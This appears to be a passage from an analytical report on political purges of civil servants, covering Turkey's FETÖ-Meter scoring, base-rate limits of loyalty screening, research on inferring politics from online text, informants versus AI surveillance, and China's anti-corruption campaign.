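Yaycı has called the FETÖ-Meter spreadsheet a "decision support program", which implies that commanders decided whom to dismiss. Using a score to choose which files to read first is reasonable, and the lower two bands required only monitoring or investigation. But a score of 3 came with an instruction to dismiss. The document listing an officer's good ratings and unusual marriage also suggests that commanders did not always look for better evidence. Yaycı's defence would be more convincing if the navy had published how often commanders rejected the recommended action.

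Daily Sabah reports that the system identified 4,500 suspects in the navy, some of whom cooperated and helped uncover others. Their cooperation is weak evidence that the scores were right, because an innocent officer would have had strong reasons to confess and name someone else. According to one officer who attended a briefing, Yaycı urged the audience to confess and promised "a safe way out". Some of Turkut and Yıldız's interviewees also described beatings and threats in custody.

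The critics' evidence also has limits. Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten former naval officers, found through personal contacts and other interviewees' recommendations. The navy had dismissed all ten, who denied any link to the movement and now live in Europe as refugees or asylum seekers. Only one had worked in the scoring unit, for three months. Some of their claims are second-hand. For example, two said they had heard that keeping a disabled baby counted as a sign of Gülenism. The closest published criterion is an "abnormality" in health records. The scorecard is better evidence than the interviews because a journalist sympathetic to the government published it and its designer vouched for it.

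Accounts differ on the number of criteria. Şener's card had 58 main criteria and over 200 sub-criteria. The state news agency reported that the system had started with 29 main criteria and grown to 70, with 249 sub-criteria. Yaycı spoke of 97 main criteria and about 290 sub-criteria. These figures probably come from different versions of the system. If so, an officer's score could rise only because the unit had added a criterion.

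Turkut and Yıldız also write that all 20,311 military dismissals up to that point, "without exception", relied on the FETÖ-Meter. That is almost certainly too strong, because the government was already dismissing officers by decree in July 2016, several weeks before the unit began work. Turkut and Yıldız themselves mention a separate army system called SORI. Babacan's newspaper report *Software to identify Gülenists within the military* describes another scoring program for the armed forces. It coded people green, yellow or red, and those coded yellow or red faced further investigation. It reportedly gave negative points both for suspiciously rapid promotion and for disciplinary notes.

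### Dismissals since the emergency

The state of emergency ended in July 2018, but a new law let the government go on dismissing civil servants without disciplinary proceedings for another three years. The defence ministry put dismissals from the armed forces at 21,650 in April 2021. By July 2026 the total had reached 24,008, and the government had stripped 2,198 retired personnel of their ranks, according to the defence minister, Yaşar Güler, quoted in Samanyolu Haber's *15 Temmuz sonrası TSK'da tasfiyenin bilançosu* (2026). He said the effort would continue until no one with links to the movement remained in the forces. Dismissals have slowed greatly, and the government has rebuilt the senior ranks, which had shrunk to 206 generals and admirals and now have more than before the coup attempt, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's senior military ranks rebuilt over decade* (2026).

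The education minister put dismissals from his ministry at 33,000 in July 2026, as Haberler's *Bakan Tekin* (2026) reports.

Criminal cases reached far more people. According to justice ministry figures in Haberler's *FETÖ/PDY soruşturmalarında 720 bin 580 kişiye adli işlem yapıldı* (2026), the authorities have taken legal action against 720,580 people over alleged links to the movement, with 636,744 cases decided and 83,836 still open. *Adalet Bakanlığı 10 yıllık FETÖ bilançosunu açıkladı* reports that about 127,000 people have been convicted, which is about one in five of those whose cases are over.

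This is not the purge's accuracy rate, because the people facing legal action were not the same group as those dismissed, and dismissal requires less proof than conviction. Courts also relied on some of the same evidence as the dismissals, including ByLock and Bank Asya records, so a conviction does not independently confirm that the person was disloyal.

### What modern AI would add

The FETÖ-Meter was an Excel spreadsheet with weights that people set by hand, though it is sometimes described as artificial intelligence, including in the foreword to Turkut and Yıldız's report. A machine-learning system would instead estimate the weights from past cases in which someone had already established who was a Gülenist.

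Turkey had no reliable collection of such cases. It had only confessions, dismissals and convictions, many of which rested on the criteria in question. A model trained on them would learn to reproduce the purge's decisions, and it might look very accurate because its developers would test it against the same doubtful verdicts.

AI would not have made the first decrees much faster, since officials listed more than 50,000 people within seven weeks without it. It could have made much more difference to the use of the ByLock messages, because a language model could have read all 17 million and summarised what each user had discussed. The government could then have widened the purge to people merely mentioned in the messages, or narrowed it by clearing users who had only exchanged greetings.

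A language model could also have written a plausible paragraph justifying each of the 125,678 dismissals. The decrees would then have appeared to meet the Venice Commission's demand for individual treatment, even if no official had considered any of the cases.

Software could also have caught some of the mistakes. One former officer said that his navy file recorded accounts held at Bank Asya in 2017, although the bank had closed in July 2016. The navy could have found that error and the 96-hour ByLock session with a simple check of dates, without AI.

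Once Şener had published the spreadsheet's scorecard, anyone, including the people it was used against, could add up the points and show that a successful career was enough for dismissal. If a neural network had learned the same bias against successful officers, outsiders would have needed access to the model and many test cases to discover it.

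## How accurately loyalty can be inferred from digital traces

The Turkish navy had no reliable way to check how often the FETÖ-Meter was right. Even if the tool had judged nine in ten officers correctly, it could have flagged far more loyal officers than disloyal ones if few officers were disloyal. The same problem arises whenever screeners look for something rare, whether they use a spreadsheet or a language model.

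### Why most flagged officials may be loyal

A screening tool's sensitivity is the share of disloyal officials that it flags. Its specificity is the share of loyal officials that it correctly leaves alone. The base rate is the share of the screened population that really is disloyal. Together they determine the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged officials who really are disloyal:

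PPV = s·b / (s·b + (1 − p)(1 − b))

Here s is the sensitivity, p the specificity and b the base rate. The numerator represents the disloyal officials the tool flags, and the denominator adds the loyal ones it flags by mistake.

Suppose a government uses an AI tool to screen 100,000 officials, of whom 2% are disloyal. (By official figures, 1.5% of Turkey's armed forces joined the 2016 coup attempt.) If the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, it catches 1,800 of the 2,000 disloyal officials but also flags 9,800 of the 98,000 loyal ones.

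| Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1,800 | 9,800 | 200 | 15.5% |
| 2% | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1,800 | 980 | 200 | 64.7% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 69.2% |

A vendor could truthfully call the first tool 90% accurate, but a rule that declared everyone loyal would be 98% accurate and identify no disloyal officials. Specificity matters most when disloyalty is rare. If the first tool caught every disloyal official but kept its specificity of 0.9, its PPV would rise only to about 17%.

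The PPV also rises with the base rate, and an incumbent can raise the base rate by widening the definition of disloyalty. If the definition includes voting for another party, half the staff might count as disloyal. The tool would then look much more accurate without being any better at finding saboteurs.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a hypothetical example of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes a test more accurate than the evidence on polygraphs supports. If examiners set the test to catch 80% of spies, 1,606 employees fail, and only eight of them are spies. If examiners make the test harder to fail, it classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly and only 41 fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

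The National Research Council concluded that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, a bad result should only trigger a detailed investigation and should not be a basis for personnel action. Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they often have a more accurate test for those who test positive. If the government in the first example gave its 11,600 flagged officials a second test with the same accuracy, about 1,620 disloyal and 980 loyal officials would fail both, for a PPV of 62%.

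A second test only works if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two language models that read the same messages would probably misjudge many of the same people. Investigators could instead look for evidence of what each person had done, but at 20 hours a case, 11,600 cases would take about 116 person-years, so AI would save much less labour.

### Early studies of likes, faces and personal traits

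There seems to be no published test of whether software can identify disloyal officials. Researchers have instead studied party preference and ideology, which many people state openly.

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) analysed the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers. It condensed the likes into 100 statistical components and used these to predict traits the volunteers had reported. The model distinguished Democrats from Republicans with 85% accuracy, often from likes with no obvious political meaning, such as Hello Kitty, whose fans leaned Democratic.

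The 85% is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model can tell which is which when given a randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen Republican. Guessing gets 50%. A screener, however, has to judge officials one at a time rather than compare one from each group. If the scores of loyal and disloyal officials formed two bell curves of equal width, a tool with an AUC of 0.85 that wrongly flagged 10% of loyal officials (a specificity of 0.9) would catch about 57% of the disloyal ones. If 2% of officials were disloyal, only about 10% of the people it flagged would be disloyal.

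The polygraph performs about as well in the laboratory. The National Research Council reported a median of 0.86 on a comparable measure but judged the polygraph too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), Kosinski applied a facial recognition algorithm to photographs of more than a million people. The algorithm correctly identified the conservative in 72% of liberal–conservative pairs from an American dating site. Human judges are right about 55% of the time in similar tasks, and a 100-item personality questionnaire reached 66%. When he trained the model on one sample and tested it on another, accuracy averaged 68%.

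But Kosinski left out the site's centrists, people who didn't know their orientation and those who chose labels such as "Green" or "Libertarian". Together, these groups made up about half of the site's users, and an agency would have to score people like them too. It was also unclear how much the predictions depended on the face itself. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, a follow-up study, notes that nobody had yet mapped which parts of a photograph the algorithms used.

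Both methods required data on many people whose politics the researchers already knew. Language models removed that requirement. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer eight traits, including age, income, occupation and location. In one example, it placed a commenter in Melbourne because he mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", a local traffic manoeuvre. Overall, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and it worked about 240 times faster than people did.

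Political views were not among the eight traits. Staab and colleagues also determined the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, and kept only those they were at least "quite certain" of. The 85.5% figure therefore covers traits that a careful human reader could already work out, and is weak evidence about people who reveal less. *GraphProfiler* (2026) still covers the same eight traits, so it leaves out political views too, and its test on real Reddit users covers only age and sex.

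### Language models and political views

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant recent evidence. It tested how well GPT-4o and a small version of Llama could classify people as Republicans or Democrats. One sample was 3,511 Debate.org users who had named their party. The other was about 2,000 Reddit users who had posted well-received comments in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The test excluded comments from those two forums.

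They reported F1 scores, which take account of both missed cases and false alarms. With two groups of equal size, guessing scores about 0.5, and the score is usually close to the share of correct answers. GPT-4o's results were:

| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One text of any kind | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| A user's non-political texts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A user's political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

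Each "text" on Reddit combined all of a user's comments in one forum. For the last two rows, Lee and colleagues counted only the texts about which the model was most confident. Its least confident guesses were about as good as chance, while its most confident scored above 0.8. GPT-4o also outperformed most of the conventional classifiers the researchers trained for the task. Words that accompanied confident guesses included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift".

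A general-purpose model could judge the politics of four in five Reddit users from conversations about other subjects, which is impressive, but it would be a poor way to find a small minority. If 2% of 100,000 officials were disloyal, and a government's screening correctly classified 80% of the disloyal and 80% of the loyal, it would flag 1,600 disloyal officials and 19,600 loyal ones. Only 7.5% of those flagged would be disloyal.

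*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) found similar accuracy for single messages. The same small version of Llama identified a member of Congress's party from one tweet 64.4% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations did much better, scoring up to 0.945 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An agency with technical staff might therefore infer party more accurately from a model's activations than from its written answers. But the researchers had to train the classifier on tweets from people whose party they already knew.

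Ads are a much weaker source. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to infer the party preferences of 891 Australian volunteers from the ads they had seen on Facebook. Given some background on Australia, the model chose correctly among five options for 41.6% of them. Guessing Labor every time would have worked nearly as well, since 37.15% of the volunteers supported Labor. Chen and colleagues call the model's result dramatically better than their baselines, but one of those scored 3.14%, evidently because it always guessed the conservative Coalition, which very few of the volunteers supported.

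Some much higher figures are for classifying statements rather than people. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), a larger Llama model sorted political statements into left and right with 98% accuracy on one dataset and 84.5% on another. But an official who writes a left-wing sentence may be quoting someone, summarising a policy or arguing for a view she doesn't hold, so an agency that used such software to classify its staff would get less accurate results.

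GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's best models are much more capable, so they would probably beat these scores where the text contains usable clues, but they can't infer what the text gives no evidence of. When Chen and colleagues tested several models on 100 short browsing sessions, the newer GPT-5 identified the party in 25% of them, the same as the average human judge, and the older Gemini model in 32%. The sample is too small to rank the models, but the results don't suggest that greater capability solved the problem.

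### How the choice of sample inflates accuracy

Accuracy depends heavily on whom researchers test. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracies from 66% to 97% for the better-performing earlier methods. Nearly all the tests used people who discuss politics, and some used only politicians, who are easier to classify. One method's accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 97.2% depending on the users, and was highest for people who followed politicians' accounts. Another method reached 78% on about 42,000 people with party registration records, a figure probably closer to what an agency could expect from a broad population.

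The task is even harder when it includes people in the political centre. Pelrine and colleagues describe a classifier that was right less than half the time when it had to choose between left, right and centre. As early as 2013, Cohen and Ruths, in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, found that published accuracies were nearly 30% higher than researchers could expect for general Twitter users.

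The same reservation applies to the newer work by Lee and colleagues, who acknowledge that their users were more willing than average to reveal their politics. Civil servants are likely to be less willing, especially in messages their employer can read. Most work emails are also about budgets, meetings and cases. GPT-4o did worse on topics further from politics, such as sports and fashion, and a procurement officer's inbox may contain even fewer clues. Officials who know about the screening can also censor themselves.

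An agency could look at officials' private social media accounts, where people write more freely, but it would have to match each account to the right official. Matching mistakes, like the false positives on Turkey's ByLock list, would add to the model's errors.

### Why party preference is not disloyalty

Even a perfect test of party preference would identify disloyal officials poorly. Suppose 40,000 of 100,000 officials support the opposition and 2,000 officials would sabotage lawful orders. If every saboteur were an opposition supporter, dismissing all opposition supporters would still remove 19 loyal officials for each saboteur. The test would also miss those of the incumbent's voters who would refuse an order they thought illegal.

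To build a better tool, developers would need a large set of officials whose loyalty had been reliably established. They can check party affiliation against a registration record or a person's own statement, but they have no comparable record of disloyalty, partly because incumbents use the word for anything from private disapproval to plotting a coup. An official who has never received an objectionable order may also not know whether she would obey it.

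Past dismissals are the most obvious substitute, but a model trained on them would copy the first screeners' decisions, as it would have in Turkey. If the first purge had a PPV of 15.5%, about 85% of the "disloyal" examples in the training data would be loyal people, and each new round of dismissals would add more mislabeled examples. Nobody could correct these errors by observing later behavior, because dismissed officials can no longer show that they would have followed orders.

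Polygraph researchers have faced the same difficulty. The National Research Council found that studies of real examinations often lacked an independent way to establish who had lied, and that some included cases whose outcome the examination had affected. It also distinguished questions about a specific incident from general ones, such as whether someone had ever revealed classified information. An employee may not know what counts as a truthful answer to a general question, and a question about loyalty is vaguer than one about revealing classified information.

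Software would give more reliable results if an agency used it to investigate conduct instead of loyalty. A model could search for evidence that someone had deleted a file or leaked a document, and a person could then check the records. But this would be a disciplinary investigation, and it would not give an incumbent a list of people who might resist in future.

### When an inaccurate score is good enough for a ruler

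Whether these errors deter a purge depends on what they cost the person ordering it. Let q be the probability that an official is disloyal, c_FP the cost of a wrong dismissal and c_FN the cost of missing an opponent. Dismissing the official has an expected cost of (1 − q)·c_FP, because he may be loyal. Keeping him has an expected cost of q·c_FN. Dismissal is therefore the cheaper choice when:

q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

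Both losses are the decision-maker's own, so the salary and reputation that a wrongly dismissed official loses count only as far as the decision-maker cares about them or has to compensate the official for them.

Inaccuracy alone may not stop a purge, because some rulers may rather dismiss many loyal people than miss one opponent. A manager who thinks a wrong dismissal is nine times as bad as a missed opponent would need to be 90% sure that someone was an opponent before dismissing them, and none of the three tools in the first table is that reliable. A ruler who fears a coup might think a missed opponent is 19 times as bad as a wrong dismissal, so he would need to be only 5% sure. He would dismiss all 11,600 people flagged by the first tool, knowing that about 9,800 of them were probably loyal.

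There is historical evidence that rulers reason this way. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) models a dictator who has poor information about his enemies, and concludes that he will knowingly imprison and kill people who are not enemies. The paper compares the model with formerly secret archival records of Stalin's three major repressions. A dictator's choices can fit the model even if he never made such a calculation, but the model does explain why a regime may not stop when its errors are obvious.

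Quotas can lower the threshold for dismissal even further. According to VoxEU's *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*, Stalin's regime judged its security police by whether they fulfilled planned "limits", much as it judged factory managers. If a ministry with 2,000 disloyal officials must dismiss 10,000 people, at least 8,000 of them will be loyal, however accurate the software is.

Wrong dismissals usually hurt even an autocrat. They remove expertise and create enemies, and where courts are independent they can lead to reinstatement and back pay. Each of these effects raises c_FP, and so raises how certain a self-interested ruler would want to be before dismissing someone. An inaccurate test may still be useful to an incumbent. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening could deter misconduct and elicit admissions because employees believed in it, whether or not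 it worked.

More accurate AI would not necessarily mean fewer wrongful dismissals. If a tool screened 100,000 people, 2% of them disloyal, raising its specificity from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut wrongful dismissals from 9,800 to 980 under a ruler who dismisses anyone with at least a 5% chance of being disloyal. But a more cautious ruler, who dismisses only people more likely than not to be disloyal, would dismiss nobody with the old tool and 2,780 people with the new one, 980 of them loyal.

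## Whether AI can replace informants and denunciations

An official who despises the president may tell only her husband or a friend at work, and software can't score a conversation that nobody recorded. Past purges depended on people willing to report such conversations. Turkey's government compiled its lists partly from what colleagues and neighbours told it, and Truman's loyalty boards relied on unnamed accusers. If AI could replace these informants, an incumbent could look for disloyalty even in a ministry where nobody would inform.

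### How much secret police relied on the public

Mann (1979), in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, tested the Gestapo's reputation for seeing everything with a sample of 825 cases from the surviving files of the Nazi secret police's Düsseldorf office. Reports from the public started 26% of the cases, more than any other source. The Gestapo's own observations and its regular informants together started 15%, and statements under interrogation another 13%. Mann thought the public's true share was at least a third, because many people told a local party official or a charity collector, who passed the tip on.

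The historian Robert Gellately found an even higher share in Würzburg, where denunciations started 57% of the Gestapo's investigations into sexual relations between Jews and non-Jews. His figures on "friendly relations" between Germans and Polish workers, which the University of Oregon reproduces, show that denunciation was the largest source of cases in nearly every region he sampled, and that none of those cases began with the Gestapo's own observations.

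People who informed did not necessarily support the regime. Gellately, in *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* (1997), argues that historians should therefore rethink what they mean by consent. In Mann's sample, 37% of the public's reports were made to settle private conflicts and 24% came from political loyalty, while the files gave no motive for the rest. Most of the reports made to settle private conflicts were knowingly false. One man hid a communist leaflet in the sofa of his lover's husband and telephoned the Gestapo, then confessed after it arrested her as well as her husband. In 1941 the director of a metals research institute accused an engineer of copying secret papers. The Gestapo discovered that the two men were fighting over a patent, dropped the case and gave the engineer a statement clearing his name.

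German officials had less choice about informing than other citizens. A law of January 1937 required them to report anything that might endanger the state or the Nazi party, even if they learned of it off duty.

In *Judge Thy Neighbor*, the sociologist Patrick Bergemann compares denunciations in Nazi Germany, the Spanish Inquisition and seventeenth-century Russia. He writes that authorities can obtain denunciations through threats and rewards, or they can act on whatever people bring them, which lets individuals use the state against people they dislike. Bergemann concludes that authorities control a population most effectively when they give accusers the most freedom to choose the targets. He told Knowable Magazine that the decision to report also depends on a person's loyalties and on whether they expect reward or retaliation from peers or the authorities.

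East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, recruited its sources more systematically. BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files, counts 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988. In a country of 16 million, that is about one collaborator for every 85 people. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports an estimate by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs that 620,000 people informed for the Stasi at some point.

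### What informants supply and what they cost

An informant can report conversations that leave no official record, such as those at a dinner or on a car journey. He knows whether a remark was a joke and whether the speaker says such things often. His handler can send him back to raise a particular subject. He can also testify, which matters if the incumbent has to justify a dismissal.

Informants need pay, favours or supervision, and some of their reports are false, like those in Düsseldorf. They also gain some power over the ruler, because they decide whom to name and whom to protect, and a ruler with no other source can't easily tell when they are settling scores. The officers who run informants may exaggerate too, as secret policemen with recruitment targets did in Eastern Europe.

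The damage done by informants can outlast the regime that used them. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring places across administrative borders within East Germany that had different densities of Stasi spies. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on places trusted each other and public institutions less, and had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. Comparing neighbours makes it less likely, though not impossible, that the spying merely followed existing differences between regions.

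A ruler might avoid some of this damage by using software. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital and in-person surveillance both discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce trust between people or the regime's legitimacy. Xu's explanation is that digital surveillance involves no human agent intruding on anyone's private life. The result on legitimacy is less convincing than the result on trust, because students may be guarded when answering questions about a government that watches them. If Xu is right, officials who would shun a colleague for informing might tolerate a program that scans their email.

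### Testing the case for replacing informants

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues in general terms that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. For AI to replace informants inside a government, officials would have to leave enough of their real opinions on record, models would have to be able to read the whole record and judge what it meant, and the incumbent would have to need only a few loyal people.

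Reading what employees write is no longer much of an obstacle. If each of 2.3 million federal employees wrote 4,000 words a day, a generous assumption, they would produce about 12 billion tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, a model could read all of it for roughly $12,000 a day, or $3 million a year. The Stasi's full-time staff would have cost far more. Fairly ordinary operators can also do such monitoring. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool and to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests.

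It is much more doubtful that officials leave enough on record for AI to replace informants. Employers hold staff emails and chats and, increasingly, automatic transcripts of video meetings. Conversations at lunch, in corridors and at home mostly go unrecorded. A government could plant microphones and use AI to transcribe the recordings, as typists once did, but somebody would still have to choose the rooms and install the devices. This is feasible for a few dozen generals but would be a huge undertaking for a whole civil service.

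Encrypted messages pose a similar problem. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end can display the text, so an agency has to seize a phone, hack it or persuade someone in the conversation to act as an informant and hand over a copy. Encryption sometimes fails, as it did for ByLock's users in Turkey. Even when it works, there may still be records of who contacted whom, but they don't show what anyone said.

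Recorded conversations are also unlikely to be representative. People planning to resist an order have the strongest reason to discuss it in person, while someone who complains loudly in a work chat may be harmless. A program that reads every message could therefore find thousands of people who complain and miss the few the incumbent fears most.

AI can judge what some messages mean, but not all. Suppose an official writes "another triumph for the department" after a botched announcement. A current model would probably recognise the sarcasm if earlier messages mentioned the mistake. If her colleagues had discussed the mistake only in the corridor, the same words would look like praise. A better model can't fully fix this, because the missing information is not in the text. A colleague who was there would recognise the sarcasm at once. The model's errors would add to the false positives that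 any search for a small minority produces.

An incumbent could try to fill the gaps by having a chatbot pose as a sympathetic colleague online. Like an informant, the chatbot could raise a subject, but only in writing and only with people who trust strangers.

### Evidence from China on human agents

China is the best place to look for evidence on whether a surveillance state still needs many loyal people, because it has invested heavily in both technology and personnel. Most of the research is about how the state controls the public rather than its own officials.

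Xu (2021) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt* that digital surveillance lets a dictator identify who really opposes him. Without this knowledge, he has to buy off the whole population with public services. Once he can identify the radicals, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu found that after Chinese counties acquired digital surveillance systems, arrests of political activists rose and the provision of public goods fell, as the theory predicts. Spending on public security also rose. It might have fallen if software had mainly replaced people, although the new equipment could account for some of the increase.

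Other work suggests that the technology has so far supplemented human surveillance rather than replaced it. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei attributed the Communist Party's control less to facial recognition and location tracking than to its organised use of people. A researcher writing for Just Tech found human agents still at work in Shaanxi Province in 2023. *Dancing with anklets* (Zhou, 2025) found that the digital village system in a rural county, a national pilot, required significant money and labour. *Outsourcing Surveillance* (Ong, Nie and Lee, 2026) uses more than 3,000 procurement documents to show that Chinese authorities pay private companies to do much of their online monitoring. An authority that lacks technical skill thus comes to depend on contractors as well as informants.

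The most informative recent study, by the sociologist Han Zhang, concerns China's "grid workers", whom local governments employ to each watch over a set of households and mediate disputes. They often skip patrols or file empty reports, and their superiors used to have little way of knowing. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), Zhang's team used 51,611 procurement contracts to identify cities that had begun to monitor grid workers with location tracking, body cameras and compulsory live photographs. Protests fell in those cities, and Zhang found that watching the public and watching the workers independently reduced protest.

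In Zhang's cases, digital tools made human agents more useful by making it harder for them to shirk. An incumbent could monitor his own informants in the same way, which would weaken one source of their power over him. But location tracking that shows whether a worker went on patrol doesn't show what she thinks of the government, and it would not have shown whether a Düsseldorf informer was lying.

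A purge may also need fewer people than policing a city. Grid workers have to visit homes and calm people down, whereas a personnel office can dismiss someone by letter. The incumbent might need only a few technicians to search the messages and a few officials to approve the list of dismissals. So the claim that a few loyal people are enough is more plausible for dismissing civil servants than for controlling the public, as long as disloyalty shows up in the messages.

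### Whether AI would multiply denunciations

AI might instead lead governments to invite more denunciations, because it reduces the work of processing them. The US Department of Homeland Security's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* (2025) describes a system, in use since May 2025, for handling tips sent to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A language model writes a short English summary of each web tip, whatever its original language, and recommends a category from a fixed list. Analysts then review the details. The department says this helps them reach urgent tips sooner. The system doesn't screen officials for loyalty, but an agency could easily adapt the design to handle complaints about its staff.

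However, sorting tips is useful only if people send them. In January 2025 OPM gave agencies a letter for their staff about the administration's ban on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. HuffPost's *Internet Spams Trump's 'DEI Truth' Tip Line With Porn, 'Simpsons' Jokes* reports that the letter asked employees to report attempts to "disguise" such programmes with coded language and threatened "adverse consequences" for those who kept quiet. The letter gave an email address for tips, and versions of it went out at several departments, including Homeland Security and State.

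The EPA, which had more than 15,000 employees at the time, sent its own request asking staff to name any remaining office, job description, contract or programme devoted exclusively to DEI. ProPublica filed a public records request for the messages that had arrived by 1 April 2025. The EPA replied that it had received some messages from staff addresses, but that none identified colleagues still doing diversity work.

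That result is striking but narrow, because the EPA had also given its staff OPM's address and some may have written there instead. OPM did not answer ProPublica's records request or its questions, so it is not known how many reports it received or whether anyone lost a job because of one. There may also have been little to report, since the EPA had moved quickly to close its diversity programmes. One former manager attributed the result to his colleagues' commitment to the agency's work. Bergemann's research suggests that employees also held back because they could expect hostility from the rest of the office, and no obvious reward, for informing on a colleague.

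Outsiders tried to sabotage OPM's inbox. Social media users proposed sending it film scripts and signing it up for pornographic websites. OPM declined to say whether this had affected its work. A similar campaign against an ICE telephone line during Trump's first term left more than 98% of calls unanswered.

A language model could discard film scripts in seconds, and OPM could have accepted mail only from government addresses. But the saboteurs could also use AI to generate thousands of plausible accusations, each with a real employee's name and a believable job description, and investigators would have to check them. An employee with a grudge could do the same, and would no longer need to write well to sound credible. Tip lines open to the public may therefore become nearly useless, while those that require a staff login would suffer less.

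AI could also help expose malicious tips. In one Düsseldorf case, a man accused a former friend of drawing caricatures of Hitler. The accuser had been the lover of the artist's aunt, and she had later testified against him in a criminal trial. Software that searched court records for links between accusers and accused might have found this in minutes. But this would help only if the incumbent wanted to know which tips were malicious. In the Düsseldorf case, witnesses confirmed the private quarrel, and the Gestapo still sent the file to prosecutors.

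### How a tip could guide a search

An incumbent can use informants and software together. In 2025, the EPA searched the computers and email accounts of employees who had signed a critical open letter while they were on leave, according to E&E News' *Inside EPA’s hunt for employees who signed the dissent letter*. A denunciation could start the same kind of search. Reading years of one person's messages used to take an investigator weeks, which limited how many tips an agency could pursue. With a language model, it could follow up every tip, including trivial ones.

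Honest tips would also make the software more reliable, because a larger share of the people it screened would be disloyal. If the tips came mostly from feuding neighbours and rivals for a patent, the people named might be no more disloyal than anyone else, and a long enough search would still find something embarrassing about many of them.

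## China's anti-corruption campaign and its use of data

A government that can find an offence in almost anyone's past can purge officials without proving disloyalty. It can wait until an official becomes inconvenient and then investigate him for something his colleagues have also done. He may well be guilty, but the decision to investigate him and not them is political.

Suppose that 600 of a ministry's 1,000 officials have taken improper gifts and investigators have time for only 60 cases. If they choose all 60 from a rival's supporters, every verdict can be correct and the result is still a purge. A court hearing the cases one at a time would see nothing wrong. The other 540 also have a reason to support their superiors. Zhu and Zhang (2016), in *Weapons of the Powerful*, cite the political scientist Susan Shirk's observation that when superiors can bring charges at will, officials treat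 not being charged as a favour and repay it with political support.

Conditions in China have long suited this method. Zhu and Zhang write that the country's definition of corruption covers sums as small as 5,000 yuan, as well as dishonesty and adultery. Since the 1990s, officials' first offences have typically gone undiscovered for five to eight years, so most provinces have probably accumulated many hidden cases. A scholar interviewed in Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026) argued that uneven enforcement can be a deliberate strategy, not just a sign of weak capacity, though it can also lead to arbitrariness and distrust.

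### Investigators, detention and political offences

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) enforces the rules of the Chinese Communist Party, which has around 100 million members, including almost all senior officials. In 2018 the government created the National Supervisory Commission, which works jointly with the CCDI and covers all public employees, whether or not they belong to the party. The party also sends inspection teams to provinces, ministries and state companies to interview staff, collect complaints and pass on leads. In 2025 the party completed inspections across all provinces, according to China Daily (2026).

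Investigators can detain a suspect before any court is involved. Until 2018 they used a system called *shuanggui*, which required the suspect to appear "at an appointed time and place" and then cut off contact with colleagues, family and lawyers. Prosecutors received the case only after the party had reached its verdict. Lorentzen and Lu (2018), in *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, could not find any announced investigation that ended in dropped charges or exoneration. The Supervision Law of 2018 replaced *shuanggui* with *liuzhi*, a form of custody that has a legal basis and time limits but still excludes lawyers.

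The party has also widened the list of political offences. *From Purge to Control* (Pei, 2025) compares the 2003 discipline code with the three revisions made under Xi Jinping. The section on political discipline grew from 15 articles to 28, while the sections on integrity and other violations shrank from 103 articles to 61. The 2015 revision banned "recklessly criticizing" major party policies. The 2018 revision made disloyalty to the party an offence punishable by expulsion, and the 2023 revision added privately reading banned material online and "seeking political patrons".

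Pei then examined 230 officials who had received the harshest penalties, mostly in 2023 and 2024. He estimates that about 10% of the senior officials and perhaps 25% of the mid-level ones had broken the new political and organisational rules. A much more common charge was "resisting investigation", which covers destroying evidence or giving false information and applied to 30% of the senior officials and 77% of the mid-level ones. An official can commit this offence only after investigators have chosen him, so the charge helps them secure a conviction but doesn't explain why they picked him.

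### How many people the campaign punishes

| Year | People punished |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | 182,000 |
| 2014 | 232,000 |
| 2015 | 336,000 |
| 2016 | 415,000 |
| 2017 | 527,000 |
| 2018 | 621,000 |
| 2019 | 587,000 |
| 2020 | 604,000 |
| 2021 | 627,000 |
| 2022 | 592,000 |
| 2023 | 610,000 |
| 2024 | 889,000 |
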